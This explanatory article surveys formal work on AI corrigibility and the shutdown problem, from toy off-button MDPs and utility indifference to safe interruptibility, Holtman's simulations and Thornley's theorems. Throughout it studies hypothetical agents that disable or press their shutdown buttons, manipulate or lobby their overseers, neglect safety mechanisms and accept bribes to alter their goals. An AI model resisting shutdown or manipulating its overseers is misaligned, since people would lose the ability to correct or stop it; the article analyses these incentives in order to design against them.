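# How well informal AI alignment proposals have survived formalization

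## What it means to formalize an alignment idea

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Many of its central ideas began as informal proposals, stated in words, by analogy or by example, without exact definitions. Two such ideas are a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off, and a robot that finishes its task without disturbing the rest of the room. To formalize such an idea is to restate it with exact definitions, so that someone can prove, refute or compute claims about it. Formalization sometimes confirms the idea, but it can also expose a gap that nobody noticed in the prose, or show that no machine could do what the idea requires.

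### Why early alignment work was verbal

Early alignment researchers worried mostly about machines more capable than people. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) noted in *Corrigibility*, a paper on agents that cooperate with correction, that systems at or above human general intelligence did not yet exist and might not for some time. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) explained in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* that testing and formal verification apply only to particular systems that already exist. To study future systems, researchers relied on analogies, thought experiments and general arguments about what a rational agent would do.

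Muehlhauser and Hibbard proposed to study whole classes of future agents through their mathematical structure. Their main example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable way the universe might be, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI in its original form, but its definition is complete enough to support proofs. Researchers could therefore turn the informal worry that a machine might tamper with its own reward into a question about which agents would do so and when. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take direct control of their own input signals, much as laboratory rats in the 1950s pressed a lever wired to their brains' reward circuitry and neglected their food. A year later Hibbard showed that an agent can avoid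 this if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and if, instead of a reward signal, it maximizes a utility function defined on its own model of that environment.

### The turn to exact definitions

Two documents did most to set the agenda for this kind of work. The first is Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced it that December under an earlier title, together with six supporting papers, including one on corrigibility and one on value learning.

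Soares and Fallenstein argued that when a system could do catastrophic damage, extensive testing plus a gut feeling that it will go on working is not enough. They cited an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks of its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this if the simulation contained only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted to know precisely what problem a system is supposed to solve and why a practical system should be expected to solve it. Work on the first question could start at once, though the second had to wait for practical designs.

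In a 2015 essay on its approach, MIRI used chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves don't follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer could carry out the full search, but the description made the problem clear, and in 1997 the program Deep Blue beat the world champion. MIRI asked whether you could write the program for an alignment problem if you had a computer the size of Jupiter. For the goal of making as much diamond as possible, you could not, because nobody knew how to make a program locate carbon atoms inside its own learned model of the world and keep track of them when the model changed.

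The second document is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by six machine learning researchers at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. They thought that discussion of extreme scenarios could become speculative and imprecise, so they wrote about accidents in the kinds of systems people were already building. They illustrated five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that route is faster, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. It might have too little human feedback to tell stray sweet wrappers from stray phones, try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor.

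Amodei and colleagues wanted experiments, but they needed definitions too. They wrote that it seems natural to penalize the robot for "change to the environment", but that the phrase is hard to formalize. Their first attempt penalized the distance between the present state and the starting state. This failed because such a robot would also resist changes caused by nature or other people.

A commenter on the forum thread *MIRI's technical research agenda* did not accept that theory could be developed before the technology, and replied that safety and capability would have to develop together.

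### A robot with an off button

A small example introduces the vocabulary. A robot cleans an office for three hours, and there is an off button on the wall. At the start of each hour, the world is in one of three states: the robot is on with the button exposed, on with the button covered, or off. While it is on, the robot has two actions, clean and cover. An hour of cleaning earns a reward of 10, and an hour spent covering the button or switched off earns 0. If the robot cleans while the button is exposed, somebody presses the button at the end of the hour with probability 0.5, after which the robot stays off. Covering always works, and nobody can press a covered button.

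These states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy specifies what the robot does in each state. A policy's expected value is the average of the possible total rewards, weighted by their probabilities. An optimal policy has the highest expected value.

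A robot that always cleans has a 0.5 probability of working one hour and earning 10, a 0.25 probability of working two hours and earning 20, and a 0.25 probability of working all three and earning 30. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 30 = 17.5. A robot that covers the button first loses an hour but then cleans undisturbed for two, which earns 20 for certain, so the optimal policy covers the button. The model includes nothing about survival or resisting people, and the result follows entirely from the cleaning time that a press would take away. If the probability of a press is 0.2 instead, always cleaning earns an expected 10 + 8 + 6.4 = 24.4, and the optimal robot leaves the button alone. Covering the button becomes optimal when the probability of a press rises above about 0.38.

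A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome, while a reward usually applies to a single step. Here the simplest utility function adds up the rewards. A designer could instead choose one that also subtracts 5 if the button ends up covered. Covering the button is then worth 15, less than the alternative's 17.5, so the optimal policy changes.

Models this small can show a problem clearly, but they are not designs for real systems. Soares and colleagues wanted their own model of a shutdown button to show the difficulties of correcting an agent. They stressed that they did not expect to use their methods to attach such buttons to real agents.

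### What a formal result can be

The most modest formal result is a definition. For the office robot, one could define "respects its off button" to mean that no optimal policy ever covers the button. Two people can then check whether a given robot qualifies and get the same answer, although the definition proves nothing by itself.

A possibility proof gives an example that meets the definition, such as the robot facing a press probability of 0.2. A counterexample refutes a general claim with a single case. The case with probability 0.5, for instance, refutes the claim that a robot rewarded only for cleaning has no reason to touch its off button.

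An impossibility theorem rules out every candidate of a certain kind. Suppose that the press probability is 0.5, that cleaning earns a positive reward *r* per hour, and that nothing else affects the reward. Always cleaning has an expected reward of 1.75*r* and covering the button first has 2*r*, so no choice of *r* produces a robot that leaves its button uncovered. The theorem is valid, but a designer can avoid its conclusion by dropping a premise, for instance by adding a penalty for a covered button. Much of the argument over impossibility results in alignment is about which premise to give up and what would be lost by doing so.

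Simulations give a weaker kind of evidence about more complicated systems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced small grid environments for this purpose. One of them, modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban, contains a box that the agent can push, sometimes irreversibly. Researchers can run a learning algorithm in this environment and see whether it avoids needless damage. Applying the result to other algorithms or environments requires extrapolation.

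### Four tests of survival

Four questions help determine how well an informal proposal has survived formalization. Does the definition match the cases people had in mind? Can any agent satisfy it? Do its modelling assumptions about what agents, people and environments are like hold for systems that people build? Has anyone other than the author checked the result?

A formal definition can easily miss part of what a word means. A robot that pushes a bookcase in front of the off button, or talks the staff out of pressing it, never performs the action "cover". Soares and Fallenstein raised the same objection to penalties for "manipulation" and "deception", arguing that an agent would have an incentive to get around the technical definitions. A definition can also be empty. The essay *Unbounded analysis* describes a theorist who builds a formal-looking paper around a symbol for the "ideal goodness"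 of a chess move without ever specifying what determines that goodness.

Even a precise and fruitful definition may miss part of the idea. MIRI's 2013 post *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* gives the example of Solomonoff induction, which predicts observations by weighing every computable hypothesis according to its simplicity. Some sophisticated thinkers believed that it solved the problem of learning from experience. But as Soares and Fallenstein explain, the method treats the learner as separate from the world, while a real learner is part of the world it is learning about.

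When it is hard to tell whether any agent can satisfy a definition, the difficulty usually comes from combining requirements. Researchers list desiderata, the properties a proposal should deliver, and each may look harmless alone. For example, a robot that stands still all day never interferes with its off button. The question becomes hard only when the robot must also keep the office clean.

An assumption that holds in a toy case can fail outside it. Several formal measures of side effects compare the results of the agent's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) observe in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing is often safe for a cleaning robot but likely to cause a crash for a self-driving car on a highway. The office example also assumes that the robot knows the exact chance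 of a press and finds the optimal policy, and a trained system may do neither.

*Unbounded analysis* concedes that nobody can run the code of an agent that needs unlimited computing power, so mistakes are more likely to go uncaught. This makes outside checks more important than usual, such as a second proof, a published counterexample or a repeated experiment.

### Arrow's theorem as a trial case

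Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting shows how an idea can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The informal idea is that a society has a will, which a fair procedure can derive from its members' preferences. Majority voting is the obvious procedure, but in 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a counterexample in which three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

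Condorcet and others after him examined voting methods one at a time. Arrow, in 1951, wrote down the properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have them. In the standard form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), there are five:

- The method handles every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
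- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always matches.
- The group's ranking of two options depends on individual preferences only through how people rank those two.

With more than two options, no method satisfies all five conditions, although each looks mild by itself. The formalized idea therefore fails the second test.

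Arrow's definition of a dictator matches the ordinary meaning of the word well, but not perfectly. The encyclopedia entry describes a committee of three that decides by majority. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. He is always on the winning side, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, though he leads nobody. The example works only because Zelig's habit limits which combinations of preferences can arise. If every combination is possible, the definition comes closer to the ordinary meaning.

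The modelling assumptions are also weakest in that first condition. Selfish people dividing a pie will never prefer a smaller slice, so a method for them need not handle that case. Only some restrictions of this kind remove the impossibility. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always yields a ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are "single-peaked". Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along one scale, such as the temperature of porridge, and each voter has a favourite point on it and, on either side of that point, likes options less the further away they are.

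Arrow's impossibility theorem has an excellent record under outside checking, after a poor start. According to *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (Yamamoto, 2023), Arrow's original proof relied largely on words. Julian Blau found minor mistakes in it, and Arrow adjusted the conditions in response. Much later, Tobias Nipkow translated two well-known short proofs by John Geanakoplos into Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof against explicit rules. The theorem stood, but *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) reports that one statement in the first proof needed a 20-line proof of its own, and that two omissions in the central lemma of the other proof blocked the translation.

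Such checking has become much easier. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021) formalized results from Arrow's field in Lean, another proof checker, and *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an AI-maintained archive of machine-checked mathematics. A proof checker establishes that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions it is given. It would accept Arrow's definition of a dictator, even though that definition counts Zelig as one, and the assumption that any group of voters might hold any preferences.

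## Corrigibility as indifference to a shutdown button

The office robot in the previous section covered its off button because a press would have left it less time to clean. Soares and colleagues argued that almost any goal creates a similar incentive. An agent that maximizes the expected value of a utility function can usually expect a higher value if it keeps running and keeps the function unchanged, so it has a reason to resist shutdown and reprogramming. This is true even if the agent knows its programmers meant to give it a different function, because the change would still score badly under its current one. They called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite these incentives.

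### Two lists of requirements

Their paper contains two lists of desiderata. The first is broad, and they offered it as a minimum:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

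The second list applies only to an agent with a shutdown button. It assumes two utility functions. The normal utility, *N*, is the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to describe the task. The shutdown utility, *S*, rewards stopping safely. The shutdown problem is to combine them into one utility function that meets five conditions:

- After a press, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
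- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise it maximizes *N*.

Soares and colleagues first rejected two easy answers. One was to make the agent uncertain about its utility function, an idea that the off-switch game later developed. They imagined an agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to require. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because the programmers' mistake is in the instructions for learning what to maximize. The other answer was to penalize the agent for deception and for blocking the button. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating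 element, and wanted an agent that had no incentive to resist.

### Deriving the compensation

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 from running and 0 from being shut down. Somebody will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5, and the agent can disable the button, which lowers its utility by 1. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Disabling it has a utility of 10 − 1 = 9, so an agent that simply maximizes expected utility disables it.

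The obvious remedy is to raise the value of shutdown to *c*. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 + 0.5*c*, and the agent still does better by disabling it if *c* is below 8. If *c* is too high, the agent does better by causing a press. Suppose pressing the button itself also lowers its utility by 1. Doing so is worth *c* − 1, which is more than leaving the button alone when *c* is above 12. Only a value between 8 and 12 avoids both failures, and if either action lowers utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2. Soares and colleagues proved in general that values too low or too high cause these failures. They considered the second potentially very dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm to make the programmers press it.

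No constant stays in the safe range for long. If *c* is 10 and the agent wins a lottery that raises the value of running to 30, leaving the button alone is worth 20 and disabling it is worth 29. If a setback instead lowers that value to 2, leaving the button alone is worth 6 and pressing it is worth 9.

The payoff therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2015 paper, had proposed this in a 2010 technical report under the name utility indifference. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, it was the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility. The 2015 paper worked out a variant for an agent that takes an action *a*, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts once more. Without a press, its utility is *N*. After a press, its utility is *S* plus a compensating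 term:

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*]

E stands for an expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term gives the agent what it would have expected from normal operation without a press. The second subtracts what it expects from shutting down. Because *f* depends only on the first action, it is fixed by the time the agent decides how to respond to a press. It cannot affect which response is best, so the agent still shuts down.

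When the agent chooses its first action, the expected value of *S* cancels out, leaving an expected utility of E[*N* | no press, *a*] whether or not the button is pressed. In the example, the compensation for leaving the button alone is 10 − 0 = 10, so leaving it alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10. Disabling the button is still worth 9, so the compensated agent leaves it alone. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will not give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press.

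### What the compensation breaks

They also proved that, until it sees whether the button has been pressed, the compensated agent acts exactly like an *N*-maximizer that believes nobody will press it. Armstrong later showed that indifference and this kind of ignorance are equivalent in a certain sense, as Everitt, Lea and Hutter note in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018).

An agent that expects no press gains nothing from a working button. If maintaining the button lowers its utility from 10 to 9.9, it neglects the button. A harsher shutdown utility does not help. If *S* assigns −1,000 to a press that fails to stop the machine, the compensation for neglect rises to 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, and the total after a press is 10 again. Arbital draws a general rule from this flaw: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that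 writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site would make no extra effort, however small, to have the machines halt on command. The design therefore fails the condition on subagents and successors.

A second flaw is that the compensation depends on the expected value of *N* given no press, which the agent can raise by controlling when the button is pressed. Suppose *N* is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of *N* given no press is 10. The compensation gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it gets 10 however the coin lands. The agent acts as if committing to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. Soares and colleagues called this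 managing the news, after a criticism that the philosopher David Lewis made of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would indicate about the world. Such an agent would take wild gambles and arrange for a press whenever it lost. It would also have a reason to remove any mechanism, or change any human habit, that leads to a press after good news.

Other formulas have the same flaw. Arbital describes an agent that gives *N* a weight of 0.75 and *S* a weight of 0.25, regardless of the real chance of a press. If an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, this agent seizes the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The button then goes unpressed only in worlds where the asteroid misses, and those worlds get three quarters of the weight.

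The 2015 paper proved that one design satisfies some of the conditions and fails others. It did not prove the shutdown problem unsolvable. Soares and colleagues wrote only that perhaps no simple combination of *N* and *S* would work. They thought counterfactual reasoning might fix the news problem. The neglect of the button looked harder to fix, because the cancellation that causes it is central to the method.

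They also doubted their own list. An agent told to maximize *N* "otherwise" and to preserve its shutdown behaviour has to know how much *N* to give up for that behaviour. If it would give up any amount, it might spend enormous resources checking repeatedly that it could still shut down. It is also unclear what shutdown means for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking everything down could keep parts of the agent running for days.

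### Learning algorithms that overlook interruptions

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied a narrower question about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They asked whether an agent will learn to avoid being overridden if an operator sometimes makes it do nothing for a few steps. An agent that doesn't learn to avoid this is safely interruptible.

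Whether a robot learns to avoid interruptions depends on how its algorithm estimates the value of a situation. Suppose a robot can earn 10 by walking through a corridor, but an operator stops it half the time, and it then earns 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values the corridor by the best action available there, so its estimate stays at 10. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action that actually followed, so its estimate falls towards 5. If a detour is worth 8, the Sarsa robot learns to take it. According to Arbital, Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa removes this problem. After an interruption, the changed algorithm updates as if the robot had taken the best action. They also proved that some guarantees of eventually optimal behaviour still hold despite interruptions, both for these learners and for a modified AIXI.

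News reports treated the result as a general solution to the off-switch problem, though Arbital reported no known claim to that effect by Orseau or Armstrong. Their agents do not modify themselves, and the definition does not require them to protect the switch. Arbital attributes the success to a limitation of the algorithms. A Q-learner's estimates assume that it will always take the best action, so they cannot account for an interruption. A more general agent that could work out from its knowledge of the world that shutdown would hurt its goals would probably not have this limitation.

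### Holtman's repairs

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) returned to the full shutdown problem and claimed to satisfy all five conditions. He developed his proofs alongside a simulator. In his running example, an agent manages a car factory. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 before people press a button to end petrol production and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. By default, people press the button after the sixth step, but the agent can give up one of its ten cars per step to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without compensation, the agent lobbied for delay, and with enough lobbying power it put off the press for the whole simulation. With Holtman's compensation, the press came after the sixth step at every level of lobbying power shown.

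Holtman's main change is to the moment from which the agent calculates its compensation. The 2015 formula starts from before the observation and averages over the futures in which the button is not pressed. Holtman's formula starts from the state of the world at the press and uses the value that normal operation would have had from there. In the coin example, normal operation is worth 0 once the coin has landed tails, so the compensation is 0 and the agent gains nothing from the arm. Holtman simulated a similar gamble, in which the agent gives up its usual 10 cars to make 20 if it wins and none if it loses, and an arm presses the button after a loss. Agents with compensation modelled on the 2015 paper gambled even when the chance of winning was only 0.3. Holtman's agent refused at 0.3 and 0.4, was indifferent at 0.5, and gambled above that, as a plain maximizer of car production would.

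Holtman proved that the new formula also gives the agent an incentive to preserve its shutdown goals, as long as a press has some chance of happening. After a press, the agent receives the shutdown reward it actually earns, minus what an agent with intact shutdown goals would earn from the same position. Tampering with the agent's shutdown goals lowers the first amount but not the second, so the agent loses reward.

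Physical damage still cancels out, because it lowers both amounts. In one simulation, the agent would not give up a single petrol car to save the equipment it needed for making electric cars after the button was pressed. Holtman added a sixth condition, that the agent must maintain whatever it needs for a minimally successful shutdown, and enforced it with a penalty of 10,000. With the penalty, the agent protected the equipment and chose to build a second assembly line that it could stop. Without it, the agent had been indifferent between a stoppable line and an unstoppable one.

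The formal proofs cover less than the claim. Holtman proved exact versions of two conditions: after the button is pressed, the agent acts just like one that has only the shutdown reward, and before then, it acts just like one that has only the normal reward, apart from the effect of the added penalty. Both proofs assume that the agent can always keep its reward function intact, so they don't cover a universe in which something irresistible scrambles it.

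The two conditions on tampering depend on how the system is engineered. The simulated agent pressed or disabled the button if doing so raised car production by 1 percent, and was indifferent if it changed nothing. Holtman therefore wanted designers to make tampering interfere with the agent's own goal. In one of his designs, an operations centre keeps sending signed messages that permit the agent to continue, and people "press" the button by stopping them. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) had found the same fragility in a naive version of indifference, where the agent accepted shutdown because avoiding the button was slightly worse for its goal.

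For the condition on subagents, Holtman relied partly on an informal argument. His simulated agent had no reason to ensure that a subagent building only petrol engines could be stopped, because the shutdown reward counted complete cars. He expected advanced agents to prefer controllable subagents anyway, since their own plans might change. That is plausible, but the formal work was supposed to replace such verbal predictions about future agents.

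Holtman's attempt at a proof also revealed a failure that nobody had predicted informally. He could not complete the proof without assuming that the world responds in the same way whichever reward function the agent contains. Without that assumption, he found, the agent could gain by building a machine that detects a pure shutdown agent and sabotages its car production. The pure shutdown agent exists only in the calculation of the compensation, but its imagined losses increase that compensation, so the real agent would lobby for the button to be pressed early. Holtman called this virtual self-sabotage and changed the formula to prevent it.

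The agent had other weaknesses. It accepted a bribe of six free petrol cars to delete its compensation term. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it accepted only bribes of more than 5,000 cars, but Holtman warned that a very large penalty could make an agent devote many resources to guarding against meteorites, or give in to barely credible threats. The agent also planned as if the button would never be pressed. In one run, it stopped production just before the press to improve its petrol-car line, and never used the improvement.

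A companion paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), replaced the button with a terminal through which people can update the agent's goals while it runs. According to the abstract, the incentive to manipulate these updates is "partially, and sometimes fully" suppressed. Holtman also found a case in which an agent that satisfies all six conditions still lobbies for other reasons.

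### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent with no stake in the button can still leave people badly informed about whether to press it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, made this part of the definition. They considered a chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it. It could ignore a request to stop, for example by opening a new chat window, or it could shape the conversation so that the request never comes. Their definition, which they call shutdown instructability, has three parts:

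- **Obedience:** if the person requests shutdown, the system and all its subagents shut down with probability 1. This must hold even for requests that the person would not ordinarily make.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect to be better off with the system off. The agent must behave in a way that ensures this.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least zero, which stands for a neutral outcome.

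Caution closes a loophole. An agent could otherwise make itself indispensable, so that even a well-informed person would never dare to switch it off.

The three parts together guarantee that the system does the person no harm in expectation. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutdown, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. Caution ensures that shutdown is worth at least zero, so the overall result is also worth at least zero.

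Alex Turner had proposed testing whether an agent would still leave people at least as well off as shutdown would, even if they changed their minds about what they want. Carey and Everitt proved that a policy passes this test for every change that leaves the person vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. A system can fail the test even if it correctly guesses when it should shut down. In their chatbot example, one policy manipulates the user, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the user says. This benefits the user as long as the guess is right, but a user who simply wants the chatbot to obey has no way to make it do so.

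By this definition, utility indifference achieves only a weak form of obedience, and only under strong assumptions, including that the agent can still obey no matter what it did before the request. Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, from 2016, does better. The agent plans for two imagined worlds, one in which something outside its control forces a shutdown request and one in which something prevents one. In the maintenance example, the agent now has to count the −1,000 that follows a press on a broken button, so losing 0.1 to maintain the button is worthwhile. Planning for a forced request also gives the agent a reason to avoid subagents that ignore shutdown.

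Neither method ensures vigilance, because an agent with nothing to gain from changing the request can still change it as a side effect of doing something else that earns it reward. Carey and Everitt constructed a case in which manipulating the person happens to earn the agent a small reward. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person, then obey the distorted instruction. The person's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutdown would have given 0.

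Their algorithm maximizes reward subject to the three parts of the definition, so it is correct almost by construction. They acknowledged that checking vigilance and caution requires the person's true utility function. Programmers who had that function could simply tell the agent to maximize it, and corrigibility was meant to protect people when the programmers had got the function wrong. The definition is therefore more useful as a target for approximate methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan, than as a procedure to implement directly.

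### What the failures are evidence of

By 2023, researchers had shown how to make an agent work normally before the shutdown button was pressed and comply afterward. They had also removed the agent's direct incentive to tamper with the button under stated conditions, but had only partly secured control over subagents. Carey and Everitt wrote that no existing algorithm met all the criteria of Soares and colleagues. Their apparent conflict with Holtman arises because they used the broad list of criteria, while Holtman used the button list and counted conditions as met when they relied on engineering measures.

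Some of the broad list was lost when the proposal was narrowed to a shutdown button. "Do not manipulate or deceive" became a rule about causing or preventing a button press. Vigilance restores part of the original meaning, but Carey and Everitt note that their definition would still allow an agent to cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The button list has no separate requirement to repair safety measures, and Holtman's sixth condition and the requirement that a shutdown request take effect only partly replace it. Telling the programmers about a fault and actively helping them correct the agent were largely dropped.

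MIRI, where three of the 2015 paper's four authors worked, treats the failed attempts as evidence that the problem is hard. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the obstacles found in toy models probably reflect even messier ones in the real world. In *Why Corrigibility Is Hard and Important*, Raemon, who worked on the supplement's website, recalled a passage saying that the real reason for MIRI's strong confidence was the intuitions gained from these attempts.

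Holtman replies that the 2015 paper showed that one approach failed, and that it somehow started a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard. He later argued that the paper's formula used a conditional probability where it needed a counterfactual. Soares and colleagues had suggested exploring that same change.

He is right about the theorems, which rule out one formula, and his own simulations show that the news problem could be fixed. But his work also partly supports the other side, because he needed an extra condition, two large penalties and a revised formula to deal with failures in a factory with five basic actions, and his model assumes that the agent's sensors report the button's state correctly. How hard the problem is for agents in general remains open, since the 2015 paper examined only expected utility maximizers, and some later designs drop an assumption of standard utility theory.

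## Later definitions of corrigibility and what each gives up

Soares and colleagues studied agents that rank all outcomes on a single scale, pursue their own task and are meant to be indifferent to whether anyone presses the shutdown button. Later researchers have tried dropping each of these features. Some leave certain outcomes unranked or split the agent's reward into several parts. Others make shutdown the agent's goal or remove its independent task.

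### Six conditions that lead to tampering

The 2015 theorems applied only to agents that maximize expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved results about a wider class of agents, which he described by their preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over trajectories. A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's life until it shuts down.

Imagine an agent that expects a press with probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or try to cause one, which raises it to 0.9. The choice affects nothing else. Thornley's first theorem assumes six conditions:

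- **Option set independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- **Backward induction:** the agent thinks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would do next and evaluates its present options accordingly.
- **Indifference to attempted button manipulation:** the agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it tried to manipulate the button.
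- **Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries:** if the agent is indifferent between two prizes, it does not mind if some probability moves from one to the other.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Better chances:** the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

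An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press of the shutdown button if it prefers running to being shut down, and to cause one if it has the opposite preference. The proof relies mainly on the last condition. An agent that prefers running also prefers a 0.9 chance of running to a 0.5 chance, and preventing the press gives it the higher chance.

This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between running and shutdown, so Thornley asked how often a useful agent could lack one. His second theorem adds an assumption called completeness, meaning that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is exactly indifferent, any improvement to one lottery makes the agent prefer that lottery. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. Its life may be short or long, it may discover between zero and five facts, and between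 two lives of the same length it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it can be indifferent about at most six pairs. It has a preference about at least 30 pairs, and each preference could give it a reason to tamper with the button.

Thornley's third theorem shows that a patient agent will often tamper even though doing so usually takes time and energy. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first, it will give up 50 facts in the first step to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, but an agent with no patience is of little use.

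A designer could try to violate the third condition by training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubted that anyone could be confident the training had worked. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy button or get another agent to block it. Nobody can yet tell whether training has produced a general aversion to tampering or only aversions to specific kinds. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when it has much more to gain from tampering than it ever did in training. Thornley went through his conditions and found that, for each one, it was unclear either whether a designer could train a useful agent to violate it or whether violating it would keep the agent shutdownable.

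### Preferences only between lives of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) gives up the completeness condition. It proposes agents that have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". The first theorem does not require completeness and still holds for these agents, but it has no consequences for an agent with no preference between running and shutdown.

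Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Thornley's example is a customer who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but who prefers mint with chips to plain mint. No set of numerical utilities can represent this, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, whose utilities must differ. Thornley defines an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

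From this and some further conditions, Thornley derived that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. Suppose a factory agent makes 4 paperclips if someone shuts it down early and 10 if nobody does, and the two are equally likely. Blocking the shutdown button raises the chance of a long life to 0.9 but reduces output by one paperclip in either case. An ordinary maximizer expects 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 paperclips if it leaves the button alone and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 if it blocks the button, so it blocks. Thornley's agent compares 3 with 4 for a short life and 9 with 10 for a long one. Blocking is worse in both cases, so it leaves the button alone.

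The agent in this example cares only about paperclips, and it is still safe to switch off. Thornley considers this the main advantage of his proposal. He calls it a third line of defence, for cases in which developers have failed both to give an agent the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. But the protection depends on tampering reducing paperclip production. If blocking the button raised production to 5 and 11 paperclips, the same agent would block it. Utility indifference has the same weakness.

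An agent with incomplete preferences can also look exploitable. A customer holding mint with chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off. An agent that foresaw such losses might fill in its missing preferences and become an ordinary maximizer. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices matter in this way, but Thornley thinks a designer only needs to know whether an agent can do it.

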